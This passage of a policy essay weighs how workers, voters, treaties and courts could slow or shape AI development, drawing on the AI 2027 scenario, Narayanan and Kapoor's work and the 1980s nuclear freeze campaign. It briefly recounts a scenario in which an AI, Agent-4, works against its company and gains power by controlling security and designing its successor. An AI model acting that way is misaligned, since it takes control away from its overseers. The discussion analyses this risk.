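Delaying both sides postpones AGI by the full six months and leaves the leader in front. This is why the demand for an international agreement matters so much to people who want a slowdown, and why a treaty differs from a local strike in kind as well as in strength.

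A one-sided interruption sets a developer back further when research is faster. When OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 10, *AI 2027* puts overall progress at about five times the normal speed, because compute still grows at its usual rate. If both developers worked at that pace, the rival's four-month advantage in the second row would equal about 20 months of ordinary progress. The real figure would probably be lower because ideas get harder to find. Even so, the leader would try very hard to avoid such an interruption, and might well ask the government to ban the strike or give it somebody else's data centres.

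If both sides stopped, the same multiplier would make a six-month pause unusually valuable, because it would hold back about 30 months' worth of ordinary progress while safety researchers caught up. In the scenario, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so they fall further behind as long as it keeps working.

Analysts disagree about whether anyone can stop both sides. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) reject the common objection that the US couldn't tell whether China was slowing down too. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the chips that stayed hidden. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government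 Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful about controls. They point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that other states can match the best models within months.

These positions conflict less than they seem. Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, which is very hard once a similar model can be downloaded. Training the next, more powerful model still takes huge numbers of chips, which only a few factories can make. A treaty might therefore delay new abilities even if it couldn't contain existing ones.

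The more serious difficulty is that the technology for monitoring data centres would, according to Alexander, take one or two years to get ready. If voters begin to demand a treaty only when the dangerous phase starts, and that phase lasts a few months, they will be too late. Campaigners who get governments to pay for monitoring technology in advance could have more effect than a much larger group demanding a treaty later.

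### A later date isn't the only thing that matters

A group may affect how fast AI develops, which people often ask about, as well as the risk of losing control of it, how concentrated power becomes, and who shares in the gains. A change in one of these doesn't always bring a change in the others.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The vote to slow down, which public anger may have helped to win, therefore delays it by about four months. But humanity survives only in the slowdown ending, because OpenBrain uses the time to replace a system that was working against the company. Power is still extremely concentrated afterwards. Ordinary people share in the gains in both endings, though in the race ending they die soon after.

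A group can change the most important outcome while barely affecting when AGI arrives, so scenario writers who look only for delays will underestimate the group's influence. A delay might also make AGI more dangerous, for example if a court stopped the most careful company for a year and AGI came only a little later.

Some measures that reduce one risk increase another. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could lower the risk of losing control while leaving two governments with power over everybody else's AI. Local bans on data centres might favour the companies that already have the most capacity, since new competitors would struggle to find a site. A generous dividend would distribute the gains differently but probably wouldn't change when AGI arrives.

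Unions and poorer countries have most often sought better pay, jobs, access and investment. They have a better chance of winning these than of delaying AGI, and for a family in Manila they may matter more than a six-month delay. But if humans lose control of AI, an agreement about sharing the gains is worth nothing, so even a group that cares only about distribution has an interest in safety.

### Months or decades?

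In a transition that lasts months, very few of these groups can change anything after it starts. Staff can refuse to work or leak a document, and a government can cut off chips or power. Voters might sway a nervous committee, as in *AI 2027*. Unions, courts, churches and UN majorities mostly need more time, so their influence would have to come from laws, contracts and habits already in place when the transition began.

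*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, takes the opposite view and predicts that the large economic and social effects will take decades. Their later *guide* explains why they separate four stages. Companies improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt, which often requires many parties to agree. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models don't remove the limits on the other stages. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

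On this view, AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, which gives people what Narayanan and Kapoor call "many points of leverage". Suppose a hospital wants AI to take over most of its nurses' decisions. The nurses' union, the insurers, the medical regulator and the courts can all change the plan. If patients die, voters can demand a new law, and over 20 years Americans will elect a president five times. A forecast that left out all these people would get nearly every important outcome wrong.

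A scenario that leaves out these groups might still be right about the date of AGI. Nurses could decide how hospitals use the next model without delaying it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry less about how fast models improve and more about deployment, so they would see the question of who can stop a training run as a distraction.

They also decline to write a rival scenario, because they don't think anyone can usefully forecast society in such detail. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. A reader therefore can't compare their cast with that of *AI 2027*. But they expect human institutions to keep most of the influence, even if AI begins to improve itself.

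The answer depends on whether the decisive harm can happen before deployment. In *AI 2027* it does, because Agent-4 gains power inside OpenBrain, where it handles the company's security and designs its own successor. Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals offers no protection against this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better technical design can overcome the outside limits on what an AI system can do. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this isn't particularly difficult. If they are wrong about either point, society could quickly lose control of AI even if it were slow to adopt it.

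One of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting judgements has held up poorly. In 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but by July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies were calling for ways to pace the automation of AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on this judgement, and they said in advance that new capabilities shouldn't make anyone doubt that argument. Still, faster automation makes it more important to find out whether the limits they rely on will hold.

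Even in a slow transition, some dangers would arrive quickly, because somebody who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and propose making society more resilient, meaning better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. Schools, hospitals and power grids would need better computer security, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would need to screen orders more carefully. This takes many more participants than a ban on releasing a model, which a president might be able to impose alone.

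More participants can also get in each other's way. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak American policymaking partly on the number of people who can veto a decision. A veto lets residents stop a data centre, but it doesn't by itself let them get anything done, and somebody else could use one to stop the spending that would protect their hospital.

### What did the nuclear freeze campaign change?

Anti-nuclear campaigners in the early 1980s faced a problem much like that of people who want to slow AI. Two rival powers were racing, and each feared stopping alone. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons together. Because both sides would stop, opponents couldn't easily dismiss the idea as surrender.

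The proposed nuclear freeze became very popular. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a rally of nearly a million people in New York in June 1982 and victories for the freeze that autumn in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one, President Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

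Historians disagree about what the nuclear disarmament campaign of the 1980s achieved. Wittner, a historian of the world disarmament movement, thinks it forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to large cuts in their arsenals. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, thinks this is too generous. He argues that the arms build-up "continued unabated", that the White House treated the campaign mainly as an electoral problem, and that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election. He also warns that former members wrote much of the movement's history.

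Later archival work gives Wittner some support. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) reviews a book by the historian Henry Maar, who found White House memos about the strength of the movement and the need to accommodate it. Cortright has himself argued that the movement was influential, so he isn't a neutral reviewer, but he accepts that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the build-up.

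The best evidence of influence concerns the MX, a new long-range missile. Reagan wanted 200, and Congress paid for 50. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalls that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to get money for its weapons. The leverage is easy to identify here because the missiles couldn't be built without Congress's money. However, some of the credit belongs to a separate campaign against the MX. Campaigners could also reduce the number of one weapon without reversing the wider build-up, in which Reagan had planned to raise total defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986.

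Protests can also push a leader into a promise that is later hard to escape, as may have happened with a treaty on medium-range missiles. In November 1981, with protests spreading in Europe, Reagan offered not to deploy new American missiles there if the Soviet Union removed its own. One American arms control official later claimed that the administration made the offer because it expected a refusal, though others denied this. But in 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, cleared the way for a deal on those terms, and Reagan's secretary of state thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". A president who endorsed a verified AI slowdown just to please voters might also find it hard to back out later.

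Gorbachev's role makes it hard to judge the campaign's effect. George Bush, Reagan's vice president, and some historians have credited American military strength for the agreements. Wittner replies that former Soviet leaders denied this, and that Gorbachev had absorbed many of the movement's ideas. All of these factors could have mattered, and nobody can test what would have happened under a different Soviet leader.

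The earlier campaign against nuclear tests raises the same difficulty. In a talk at the Wilson Center, Wittner pointed out that governments tended to do more about arms control when protest was at its height, including in the late 1950s and early 1960s. But a frightening event can produce both protest and diplomacy, and the Cuban missile crisis came less than a year before the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout by ending American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries kept testing underground and the arms race continued.

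AI campaigners would have less time than the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1980s, and less leverage over funding and location. Seven years passed between the first local votes for a nuclear freeze in 1980 and the missile treaty of 1987, which is longer than the period *AI 2027* covers. Congress could cut the MX missile by refusing to pay for it, whereas AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The missiles planned for Europe also needed particular host countries, and the Dutch government delayed its decision until 1985. An AI company that meets the same resistance can often look for another host.
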